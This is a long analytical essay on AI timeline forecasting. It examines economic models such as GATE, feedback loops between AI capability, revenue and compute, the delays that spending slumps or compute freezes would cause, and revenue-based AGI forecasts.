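The planner spends so much because it knows enough compute will eventually automate every task. Suppose full automation would double world output from $100 trillion to $200 trillion a year, and spending $20 trillion now would bring it forward by a year. The world would gain about $100 trillion in extra output, so the investment would be worthwhile even though AI was earning almost nothing at the time.

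Real investors have much weaker incentives. A company that captured 5 percent of that gain would receive $5 trillion and lose money on a $20 trillion investment. It also wouldn't know how much compute full automation required, or whether compute alone would be enough. It would have to persuade people to lend it the money, while GATE's planner can reduce what the world consumes. The main restraint on the planner is that compute becomes more expensive when production expands quickly.

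Epoch AI attributes such unrealistic results to the model's simplifications, including the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without extra equipment such as robots. Two optional features make the planner more cautious. One makes it uncertain about how much compute automation needs and lets it learn from experience. The other makes it ignore some of the benefits that research brings to others, as a private company might. Epoch AI recommends using GATE to study general patterns, not to predict specific numbers.

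The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the model in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. The model's default settings predict that the world economy will grow 23 percent in 2027. Both gave growth that fast about a one in a thousand chance. Benzell objected that the model uses a single number for how easily any kind of work can substitute for any other, so trimming a hedge and driving a bus are as interchangeable as any other two tasks. He also saw no basis for assuming that 10 percent of tasks were automated at the start. These assumptions affect how much output grows with automation, and so how much money returns to AI.

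On the demand side, GATE may be most useful for showing that investment can come long before revenue if investors are confident enough. It is much less useful for judging how confident they are.

### The economic feedback loop

Other economists have studied when such a loop would make progress keep accelerating. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, where advances in one make research in others more productive. Better chips, for instance, help software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second, economic loop. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the fact that ideas get harder to find.

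In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues base on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Here, a singularity means infinite growth in the equations, which physical limits would prevent in reality. They assume these levels of automation, so their result isn't a forecast of when automation will reach them. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

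Cunningham and colleagues divide the process into three channels. In their notation, C is AI capability, Y is output, and ε(Y, C) is the elasticity of Y to C. A is the efficiency of algorithms, and Ȧ is the amount by which researchers improve A in a given period. T is training compute, D is data, E is experimental compute, and K is the inference compute that runs AI researchers. The term s = 1 − ε(Ȧ, A) measures how quickly algorithmic improvements become harder to find.

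| Channel | What happens | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Better AI improves algorithms, which make AI better still | ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) / s |
| Training compute and data | Better AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data | ε(Y, C) · [ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)] |
| Research compute | Better AI raises output, which pays for more experiments and AI researchers, who improve algorithms | ε(Y, C) · ε(C, A) · [ε(Ȧ, E) + ε(Ȧ, K)] / s |

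If the three strengths add up to more than one, progress accelerates without any increase in outside inputs such as the number of human researchers. If they add up to less, progress slows unless those inputs keep growing. No channel has to exceed one by itself. For example, a research channel of 0.6 and economic channels totaling 0.5 would be enough.

The condition assumes that investment in each kind of compute and in data rises in proportion to output. If better AI has no effect on output, ε(Y, C) is zero and only the research channel remains. Kwa and the AI Futures Model represent roughly this case, with growth in compute as an external input.

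Output can mean either the GDP of the whole economy or the revenue of one AI company. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest reading it as AI companies' budget for compute, data and researchers, including money from investors. The choice matters because a company's budget can multiply while GDP hardly changes.

### How strong would the loop have to be?

To quantify these channels, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI. Its elasticity to training compute is about 6.5, so ten times as much training compute raises the index by about 15 points.

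Suppose that better AI improved only the budget for training compute. The loop would sustain acceleration if

ε(Y, C) · 6.5 > 1

so the elasticity of the budget to capability would have to exceed about 0.15. In practical terms, each additional ECI point would have to increase the budget by about 15 percent. That would buy about 15 percent more training compute, which would raise the index by one more point, and so on.

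A rough comparison suggests AI companies may be near this level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic's compute spending rose about tenfold between 2024 and 2026. Dividing the natural logarithm of 10 by 16 gives an elasticity of 0.14. Their combined annualized revenue rose about 16-fold between the end of 2024 and August 2026, and the same calculation gives 0.17.

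These figures probably exaggerate the effect of capability on budgets. Some of the new revenue came from customers who were just starting to use abilities that AI already had. Higher spending also improved AI, so the effect runs both ways. The periods don't match exactly either. Even if the elasticity were right, a larger budget would not buy proportionally more compute when chips are scarce.

The economic loop is far weaker if output means GDP. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent on average over three years. If capability rose by only 16 ECI points in that time, the elasticity would be about 0.0005, which is about 300 times too small. Executives may be underestimating AI, but only an enormous error would close that gap. This weakness would matter most once AI budgets approached a large share of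 GDP.

Cunningham and colleagues calibrated only the research channel, partly because they expect the wider economic loops to be slower. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so 1 percent more research effort eventually yields about 1 percent better algorithms. They also assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as the same percentage increase in training compute, which gives the same 6.5. The research channel would then exceed one if each additional ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

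Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent per ECI point. Early in 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, after models had gained 16 ECI points, Anthropic's staff were reporting that it made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true average may be below 9 percent. But they also believe the effect of each point has been increasing, which an average over the whole period would hide.

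The required gain is also uncertain. In one of the estimates they collect, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the required gain from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent estimate would be enough. The required gain would be higher if research effort has been growing faster than they assumed, which is likely now that developers run many more AI agents.

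Adding the economic channels makes acceleration easier to reach. At 9 percent, the research channel has a strength of roughly 0.56, so the other two need to contribute only 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Training compute could supply this with a budget elasticity of about 0.07 instead of 0.15. The rough estimates from AI companies' spending and revenue are above 0.07, but they are too unreliable to show that self-sustaining acceleration has begun. Still, two loops that each look too weak on their own could be strong enough together. Cunningham and colleagues leave a proper estimate of the combined condition to future work.

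### Uncertainty, delays, competition and investors' expectations

The table compares what drives spending in each forecasting model and what holds it back.

| Model | What drives spending | Highest spending | What slows the growth of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | The calendar | 1% of US GDP on one training run | The assumed spending path |
| Direct Approach | The calendar, at a rate that differs between simulations | 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output on one run | The spending ceiling |
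| AI Futures Model and Kwa | Not modelled; compute follows the calendar | No explicit limit | An assumed slowdown, from about 2030 in Kwa's version |
| Davidson | The calendar, then faster growth after the "wake-up" | 10% of world output on all compute | Chip production and slow gains from hardware research |
| GATE | A planner's estimate of future benefits | Whatever the planner considers worthwhile | Rising costs when production expands quickly |

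The Direct Approach includes a wide range of spending growth rates, but each simulation keeps the same underlying rate throughout. Spending never booms for three years and then collapses, so the model is poorly suited to estimating the effect of a crash, even though it produces a wide range of dates. With GATE's optional uncertainty, the planner changes its investment as it learns more about AI, which is closer to how investors behave.

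The models also treat construction delays differently. In GATE, a buyer who is willing to pay enough can expand compute very quickly. In reality, a new chip factory takes years to build at any price. This probably contributes to GATE's enormous initial investment. Davidson's limit on chip production is more realistic, and he allows for a delay of more than ten years before faster growth in hardware research has its full effect on chip prices. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* bases its forecast on construction delays but doesn't include the effect of AI on revenue.

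AI timeline models largely leave out competition. *GATE* uses a single planner to avoid choosing a market structure. Rival companies build similar AI models, which a single planner wouldn't do. Competition could therefore raise total spending, as each company tries not to fall behind, while making that spending less productive. It could also reduce revenue by forcing prices down. A company that improves its AI model may gain a large budget by taking customers from a rival, while the industry's total budget might hardly change. Using an elasticity measured at one company in the feedback condition can therefore make the whole industry's loop look stronger than it is.

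Expectations are harder to model, because investors often pay for capabilities that don't exist yet. GATE makes the extreme assumption that its planner has accurate knowledge of the future, unless the user turns on uncertainty. In Davidson's model, expectations change once and then support rapid growth. Neither model includes lenders who refuse to renew loans or companies that have promised to buy more compute than they can afford.

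Wachter works in the opposite direction, starting with how much people are investing in AI and calculating what they must expect in return. If the last dollar invested is expected to just break even, current spending implies that investors expect productivity to rise soon by a factor of about 2.7, though they could be badly wrong.

The feedback condition of Cunningham and colleagues can include investors' money only if budgets respond to capability in a stable way. Investors might double a developer's funding after a promising new model even if its capabilities had improved only slightly, or cut funding after a disappointing one even though AI had still improved. An elasticity estimated during a boom would then predict budgets poorly in a slump.

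## How far would a change in spending move arrival dates?

A lasting slowdown in the growth of research compute could delay AI capabilities by years, while a single poor year of fundraising would probably delay them by weeks or months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most direct estimate. In its model, if research compute grows half as fast, AI's time horizon also grows half as fast, so each further capability takes twice as long to arrive.

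The model fits the years up to 2025. Since then, time horizons have grown nearly twice as fast, and compute doesn't seem to have kept pace. If AI is speeding up the research, a slump in spending would cause a shorter delay than the model predicts. But some of the extra speed may be temporary, in which case the wait could be long even without a slump.

### From compute to time horizon

The model has two equations. In one, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

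Y = F(A · C)

The other describes research on algorithms:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here E is experimental compute, λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better.

Suppose that 1 percent more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ percent. Then, using continuous growth rates,

growth of Y = γ · (growth of C + growth of A)

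To replace the growth of A with something a forecaster can measure, Whitfill and colleagues ask what happens when experimental compute grows steadily. If algorithms improve slowly, E^λ pulls ahead of A^β and research speeds up. If they improve quickly, the remaining problems become harder and research slows down. Research settles at a steady pace when E^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, which means that

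growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

Compute has been growing so fast that algorithms would close half of any gap from this pace within months.

The last step assumes that developers keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate as total research compute, R, so

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of R

Time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if γ was also constant. If γ stays constant, time horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

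Halving compute growth here means that training compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, so it takes two years to grow fourfold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is about 0.45 and that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 14-fold and the time horizon about 3.3-fold, so the time horizon doubles every seven months. If compute growth halves, algorithmic progress eventually slows to 1.9-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 3.7-fold a year, and the time horizon doubles every 14 months.

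The figure for algorithms is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold a year.

### Testing the model

OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons rose at almost the same rate from 2018 to 2025. As with Moore's and Wright's laws, we can't tell from two steady trends whether one caused the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for a separate test of whether γ is constant.

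The researchers used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with the same algorithms, so the differences between them mostly reflect training compute. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's time horizons from other tests.

This gave them 30 data points. They let each combination of family and test have its own starting level but fitted the same slope to all of them. The shared slope accounted for about 91 percent of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906) over a roughly ten-thousandfold range of training compute.

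The largest models did slightly worse than this slope predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. A curve that flattens as compute grows fit even better, with an R² of 0.972, which suggests that γ may be falling.

Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this evidence decisive, partly because it covers only two families. It also tests only the link between training compute and time horizon. Algorithms stayed the same within each family, so the comparison can't show whether more experimental compute produces better algorithms, an assumption that half of the model depends on.

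They also added human researchers to the model, using an estimate for OpenAI in which labour has about two-thirds of the weight in research. In this version, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. Labour made little difference because OpenAI's staff was growing only 1.6-fold a year. A developer that uses AI systems as researchers could increase its research labour much faster.

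### The projection from 2025

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the delay from a plausible slowdown using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. The researchers assumed that the slower growth would continue after 2030 and that the computing power a dollar buys would keep increasing at its past rate.

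AI then reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. The slowdown in compute growth doesn't delay capabilities that arrive before it begins. The delay is longer at 80 percent reliability because AI reaches each time horizon later, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

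If γ falls as compute grows, each further improvement in the time horizon takes more compute than the last, and a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues describe their scenario as mainly illustrative, but it shows that a modest change in the fitted curve can affect the arrival date as much as the slowdown itself.

### Updating the example

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks by November 2026. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take 2.6 more doublings. On this trend, that would happen in about nine months, around September 2027. If compute grew half as fast from now on and growth in time horizons slowed in proportion, it would take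 about 19 months, until the middle of 2028.

If compute growth slowed only in 2028, as in OpenAI's projections, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at the recent pace before the slowdown, and the four-year delay in the 2025 projection would disappear.

These dates depend on how well METR measures task length. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the time horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, the wait on the current trend could be from five to 14 months.

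METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from general test scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the inferred time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from the tests had predicted. A few months of data can't establish a trend, but if the slower growth continues, AI's performance on real work could lag its test results by much more than 18 months.

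### Did compute grow faster too?

In an earlier update, METR (2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth is now nearly twice as fast. If time horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, research compute that used to grow fourfold a year would now have to grow more than tenfold a year.

The available figures are much lower. OpenAI reports that its computing capacity grew roughly threefold, from about 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025, and Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Davidson (2026) also writes in *Updates from METR report* that compute growth has not accelerated, though he gives no data. Total compute can differ from research compute, and developers could have moved some chips from experiments to training. But that would raise training compute only for a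 while, since they would eventually run out of chips to move.

One explanation for the mismatch is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Developers at first used little compute for this, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. That source of growth will weaken once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to use.

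Another explanation is that AI now does much of the research. METR examined this at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

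The effect of a slump depends on which explanation is right. The table shows the wait for a 167-hour time horizon under three assumptions about the speed-up since 2025. The last two rows assume that the old seven-month doubling depended entirely on compute and that the extra speed did not.

| Source of the extra speed | Wait if compute growth continues | Wait if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
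| Faster growth in compute | 9 months | 19 months |
| Something else that lasts | 9 months | 13 months |
| Something else that ends now | 18 months | 37 months |

Halving the growth of compute delays arrival by only about three months if the extra speed lasts without more compute. But if the extra speed was a one-off gain that has run out, the forecast is nine months too early even without a spending cut. A forecaster who considers only investment could therefore miss an equally important reason for delay.

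### Can AI researchers make up for less compute?

The main objection to the proportional model is that AI could improve its own algorithms even if compute stopped growing. If each round of improvement led to a larger one, progress would accelerate on the existing chips. Researchers call this a software-only singularity or a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming in their main model that compute is the only input to research.

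The usual reply is that researchers have to test their ideas with experiments, which need compute. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week and its researchers already propose 500. Ten times as many researchers would propose 5,000, but the laboratory could still run only 100. The extra researchers would help to the extent that they chose better experiments, designed smaller ones or caught mistakes before a run began. AI researchers also run on chips, so a laboratory short of compute would have to choose between more researchers and more experiments.

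Estimates of how much extra labour helps research differ widely. In the version of the model with human researchers, labour has two-thirds of the weight, so a tenfold increase in labour raises the combined research input about 4.7-fold if compute is unchanged. At the midpoint of the range in Kwa's timeline model, the same increase raises research output only about 1.6-fold.

The evidence from Anthropic counts against the strictest version of the reply, that research can't speed up unless compute does. Davidson argues that extra research labour has already roughly doubled the pace. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, once the laboratory has used up the easier ways to save it. Some algorithms may also help only in large training runs. He finds the evidence for faster progress strong but is unsure whether progress would keep accelerating with compute held fixed.

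Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but that doesn't show that none will appear.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew a stronger conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from their AI Futures Model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will become good enough in 2027 that a company would prefer it to its entire human research staff.

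If they are right, the timing of a slump matters more than its size. Developers have already ordered much of the compute they will use in 2027, so a funding cut that year would mostly affect later years. The cut might come too late to delay automated research, though it could still slow the AI researchers' later work. If automation takes until the 2030s, a slump could delay it by reducing the experiments that improve algorithms and the training runs that use them.

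Faster research could also offset part of a slowdown. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. In the proportional model, a twofold speed-up would cancel the effect of halving compute growth, but only after full automation.

### How an investment boom can reverse

Investment in AI could slump even if AI kept improving. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, describes an economy in which high share prices can lead to the investment that justifies them, but a loss of confidence can end that investment. He cites an estimate that planned US data-centre projects could cost about $8.2 trillion between 2026 and 2032, including power and equipment. That would be about 2.8 percent of US GDP a year, compared with 2.4 percent during the railroad boom.

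Investment in the model depends on Tobin's q, the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. When q is high, a company can create value for its shareholders by building more. Capital K grows according to

growth of K = ψ · ln(q) − δ

where ψ measures how strongly investment responds to share prices and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. For illustration, let ψ be 1 and δ be 20 percent a year. If q is 1.5, capital grows by about 20 percent a year. If q falls to 1, companies stop investing and capital shrinks by about 20 percent a year, even though the technology hasn't changed.

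High prices can last because AI does work that people used to do, which moves income from workers to the owners of capital. In the model, wealthier owners save a larger share of their money, so interest rates eventually fall and future profits become more valuable. AI also slows the usual fall in the return on new capital, because it adds to both the effective supply of labour and the stock of machines.

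These effects can give the economy two stable outcomes, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. If investors expect the high-capital outcome, they pay high prices, companies build, and the expectation can come true. If investors lose confidence partway, prices fall, companies stop building, and the economy returns to the low-capital outcome. Sufficiently productive AI removes the low-capital outcome, while costlier borrowing or equipment that becomes obsolete too quickly can remove the high-capital one.

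Caballero says a crash is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. His model has no measure of AI capability, so it can't give an arrival date. It is mainly useful to forecasters for showing why rapid technical progress doesn't guarantee continued investment, contrary to timeline models in which better AI always attracts more money.

AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI both began to seek less money. Anthropic cut its planned share sale by roughly $40 billion, about the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. But lower share prices affect arrival dates only if they lead companies to order fewer chips or build fewer data centres, and Anthropic has enough cash to put off doing either.

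A one-off shortfall would probably have little effect. If it left a developer with 10 percent less compute than planned, but its compute then kept growing fourfold a year, the developer would be about four weeks behind its original schedule. With half the planned compute, it would be six months behind. A loss of confidence would have to reduce investment for several years to cause a much longer delay.

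### If purchases stop

The chips already in data centres would keep working after a crash. Even if nobody bought new ones, researchers could continue to train models and look for better algorithms. Construction already under way would probably add some compute for a year or two, if its backers could pay to finish it.

A permanent freeze on compute would still delay arrival far more than halving its growth. In the example based on the old seven-month trend, a one-month time horizon requires about 55 times today's effective compute. Developers would reach that in 18 months with normal growth and in about three years if the growth of compute halved. If compute were frozen, the whole 55-fold increase would have to come from algorithms, and improvements would keep getting harder to find. That would take about ten years if β is 0.5 and 43 years if β is 1.

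These figures leave out AI researchers, the case where the disagreement about software-only progress matters most. They also assume that developers don't change how they use their chips. If customers left during a slump, a developer could move some inference compute to research, provided it could still pay for the chips. It could also train a model for longer. Either change would help for a time but couldn't replace years of exponential growth.

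A temporary freeze would cause a much shorter delay. If investment stopped for two years and compute then resumed its earlier growth, arrival dates would slip by roughly two years. The delay could be somewhat shorter for capabilities that arrive soon after the freeze, because algorithms would have improved in the meantime.

### If a developer loses its chips

Losing compute already in use would slow research immediately. Suppose a developer lost 90 percent of its research compute and cut training, experiments and AI researchers by the same proportion. It would keep the models it had already trained, so its capabilities would not fall. But it would add to them more slowly, at a rate of

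growth of effective compute = T · S / X

where T is the number of training operations it performs each year, S is the efficiency of its current software and X is the effective compute it has accumulated.

Cutting T by 90 percent would at first make this growth ten times slower. The rate would then partly recover, because software would improve faster than accumulated effective compute grew. However, the developer would need better software to reach each capability than it would have needed with more chips, and better software is harder to find. If research effort fell by a factor of k, progress would eventually be slower by a factor of

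N = (k · 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

For example, if k is 4 and β is 1, progress is about 6.3 times slower. The slowdown approaches a factor of k when further software improvements get harder very slowly, and a factor of 10 when they get harder very quickly.

In simulations with a version of the AI Futures Model that uses this equation, losing 90 percent of its compute slowed a developer by a median factor of about six, compared with keeping its compute constant. The 80 percent interval was 3.5 to eight. The slowdown would be even larger compared with a developer whose compute was still growing.

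In a financial crash, chips are more likely to move between companies than to be destroyed. If a developer stopped paying rent, lenders would look for another tenant, and a rival might use the same chips to train its own models. The failed developer could fall years behind with hardly any change in the date a capability first arrives anywhere in the world. The delay would be longer if the new tenants used the chips for advertising or other ordinary computing, or if no other developer could afford to run them.

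## Can revenue and adoption predict when capabilities will arrive?

Revenue pays for research, but it is also a rough measure of how useful AI has become, and some forecasters extend its trend to estimate when AI will be able to do most work. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic keeps tripling every year, it will match today's world economy in 2032, or in 2036 if it only doubles every year.

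Revenue can't reliably predict when capabilities will arrive, because it grows both when AI gains new abilities and when more people start paying for abilities it already had. In surveys, most firms report little effect on productivity so far, but firms can take years to benefit from a new technology, so the surveys are weak evidence about what AI can do now.

### Extending the trend

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the simplest method, which is to extrapolate the revenue of the leading AI companies. It puts their annualized revenue at about $20 billion in December 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031. AI could hardly earn that much without doing most of the world's paid work, so the paper treats the date as some evidence of when to expect artificial general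 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work that people can.

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $105 billion. The table shows the wait from there to $100 trillion.

| Yearly growth in revenue | Wait | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 9.9 years | Mid-2036 |
| 3x | 6.2 years | Late 2032 |
| 4.1x | 4.9 years | Mid-2031 |
| 7.5x, the pace from January to August 2026 | 3.4 years | Early 2030 |

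The growth rate affects the forecast date much more than the starting point does. The December estimate of $20 billion was out of date. The total at the end of 2025 was about $30 billion, but using that figure brings the date forward by only three or four months. Slowing growth from threefold to twofold delays it by almost four years.

Between August and late November 2026, the total rose to about $131 billion, a pace that would slightly more than double it in a year. Three months is too short to establish a new trend, especially with data this rough. Epoch AI takes the revenue figures in its dataset *AI Companies* from company announcements and press reports, and warns that no single figure is completely reliable.

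Revenue reveals abilities that tests miss, and it is harder to manipulate than a test score, which a developer can raise by training a model for that test.

The main objection is that every fast-growing technology sector has eventually levelled off. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue rarely double their sales in a year. Zoom and Moderna briefly grew that fast during the COVID-19 pandemic, but their growth then collapsed. AI could be an exception because, in principle, it can do any kind of work. That is a reason to expect a large market, but not to expect revenue to keep growing at its present rate until it fills that market.

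There is also no agreed level of revenue that indicates AGI. If AI revenue reached $100 trillion, AI would already have spread through the whole economy, so AGI would have arrived earlier, perhaps by many years.

### A range for one company

Early in 2026, one AI forecaster tried to avoid this problem by using a much lower threshold. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and was about $10 billion at the end of 2025. The forecaster guessed that the leading AI company's revenue would be between $100 billion and $10 trillion when AGI arrived. At $10 trillion, that company's revenue would equal about a tenth of world output, and the whole AI industry's perhaps half or more. If Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach the bottom of the range at the end of 2026 and the top at the end of 2028.

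Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion in late November 2026, so it may reach the bottom of the range only slightly late. When it might reach the top is much less certain. Revenue would reach $10 trillion in about two years if it grew tenfold a year, in more than four years if it tripled each year, and in almost seven if it doubled. The range covers a factor of 100, and it looks narrow only because the forecaster assumed that revenue would grow that much in two years.

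Tenfold growth would also be difficult to sustain with the available chips. If Anthropic's compute triples in a year, it must earn more than three times as much from each unit of compute to grow revenue tenfold. It could charge more or move chips from research to customers, but it can't do either indefinitely.

Some critics called the argument circular. If only AGI could earn a company $10 trillion, they said, then anyone forecasting $10 trillion is already assuming AGI. Defenders replied that the evidence was Anthropic's growth so far, which people can observe whatever they believe about AGI. That is true of past growth, but forecasters still need a reason beyond the revenue data to expect that growth to continue.

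Other critics thought $100 billion was far too low, since Walmart has sales of about $700 billion a year. But Walmart mostly competes for money that shoppers would spend anyway, while AI revenue may reflect work that no machine could do before.

A more useful objection was that AI only slightly better than today's might earn trillions of dollars after spreading through the economy for another decade. A supporter of the argument accepted this and limited the argument to the next few years. If a company reached $10 trillion in revenue by 2029, much better AI would be the more likely explanation, because businesses would have had little time to build products around older AI or reorganise their work. The same revenue in 2036 would be weaker evidence of much better AI.

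### Revenue or capability trends?

When the AI Futures Model came out, a reader asked its creators why they trusted it more than revenue. The reader argued that revenue is harder to manipulate and that comparing it with world output gives a clearer threshold than any test score. One of the modellers answered that the result depends on whose revenue a forecaster extends, since Nvidia's and OpenAI's would give different dates. A company's revenue growth also usually slows as it gets bigger, so constant exponential growth is a poor default assumption. Earlier start-ups are no better as a guide, because none approached the size of the world economy, and extrapolating from them would imply that AI never will either. To predict when growth will slow, a forecaster therefore has to consider what future AI will be able to do, which the capability model tries to estimate.

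Another participant suggested watching for unusually persistent growth. Most companies find one successful product and then improve it gradually. If AI companies' revenue keeps more than doubling even after it passes $100 billion, they are probably releasing products that can do new kinds of work.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which maintains the model, added revenue as one of three ways to estimate when AI will be able to replace a developer's entire coding staff. The other two use time horizons and how much AI speeds up programmers. The project plotted the leading developer's revenue against the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than against time. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising about 15 points a year.

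This makes the forecast depend on AI progress. If the relation held and a shortage of data centres halved the index's growth to 7.5 points a year, revenue would grow about 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold. The modellers expected revenue growth to slow anyway, so they assumed revenue was currently growing five- to sevenfold a year. They then had to guess how much the leading developer would earn when AI could replace its coders.

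The three methods gave similar dates, which made the modellers somewhat more confident. But the methods share the same estimate of how fast AI is improving and differ mainly in how much improvement they require. If that estimate is wrong, all three dates will be wrong. The modellers also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen assumptions that supported their existing views. They gave the most weight to programmers' speed, partly because the speed-up that would correspond to full automation is clearer than the revenue that would.

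### New abilities and new customers

Revenue could keep growing for years after AI stopped improving. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $300 billion and progress then stopped in August 2027, You and Bye argue, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry as more customers adopted it. A forecaster who watched only revenue might not notice that progress had ended.

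Adoption of a new technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve, as it did with hybrid corn. You and Bye suggest that AI revenue may combine several such curves, each starting when AI becomes good enough for a new use. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's annualized revenue more than tenfold, to $1 billion in 2023. Growth slowed to threefold in 2024, then sped up again after coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became much more useful in late 2025.

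The table compares two invented cases. In the first, AI gains one useful ability, which can eventually earn $100 billion a year. Revenue from it reaches 5 percent of that amount in the first year, then 20, 50, 80 and 95 percent. In the second, AI gains another ability every two years. Each new ability has ten times the market of the last and follows the same pattern of adoption.

| Year | Revenue from one ability | Revenue if a new ability arrives every two years |
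|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 3 | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| 4 | $80 billion | $280 billion |
| 5 | $95 billion | $1,095 billion |

Revenue quadruples between the first and second years in both cases, so nobody could yet distinguish them by sales alone. By the fifth year, revenue in the second case is more than 11 times as high as in the first.

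Griliches could tell from local yield tests when good hybrid seed had arrived. AI forecasters know when developers release models, but usually don't know which abilities customers are paying for. A jump in sales after a release may come from a new ability, or from customers who had already been meaning to try AI.

Developers can also earn more from each dollar of compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Better models could explain that, but so could higher prices or using a larger share of chips to serve customers. Combining the two companies' revenue at least cancels out the effect of customers switching between them.

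### What AI is worth to its users

Revenue also understates AI's value to its users, many of whom pay nothing. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated this value by asking American users whether they would give up all tools like ChatGPT for a month in exchange for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random for each person. The share who refused each amount shows how many users value a month's access at more than that amount.

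They surveyed about 1,500 people in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. The average value users placed on AI rose from $98 to $124.50 a month. The typical user valued it much less. In 2026, half would have given it up for about $11, while 12 percent refused even $500.

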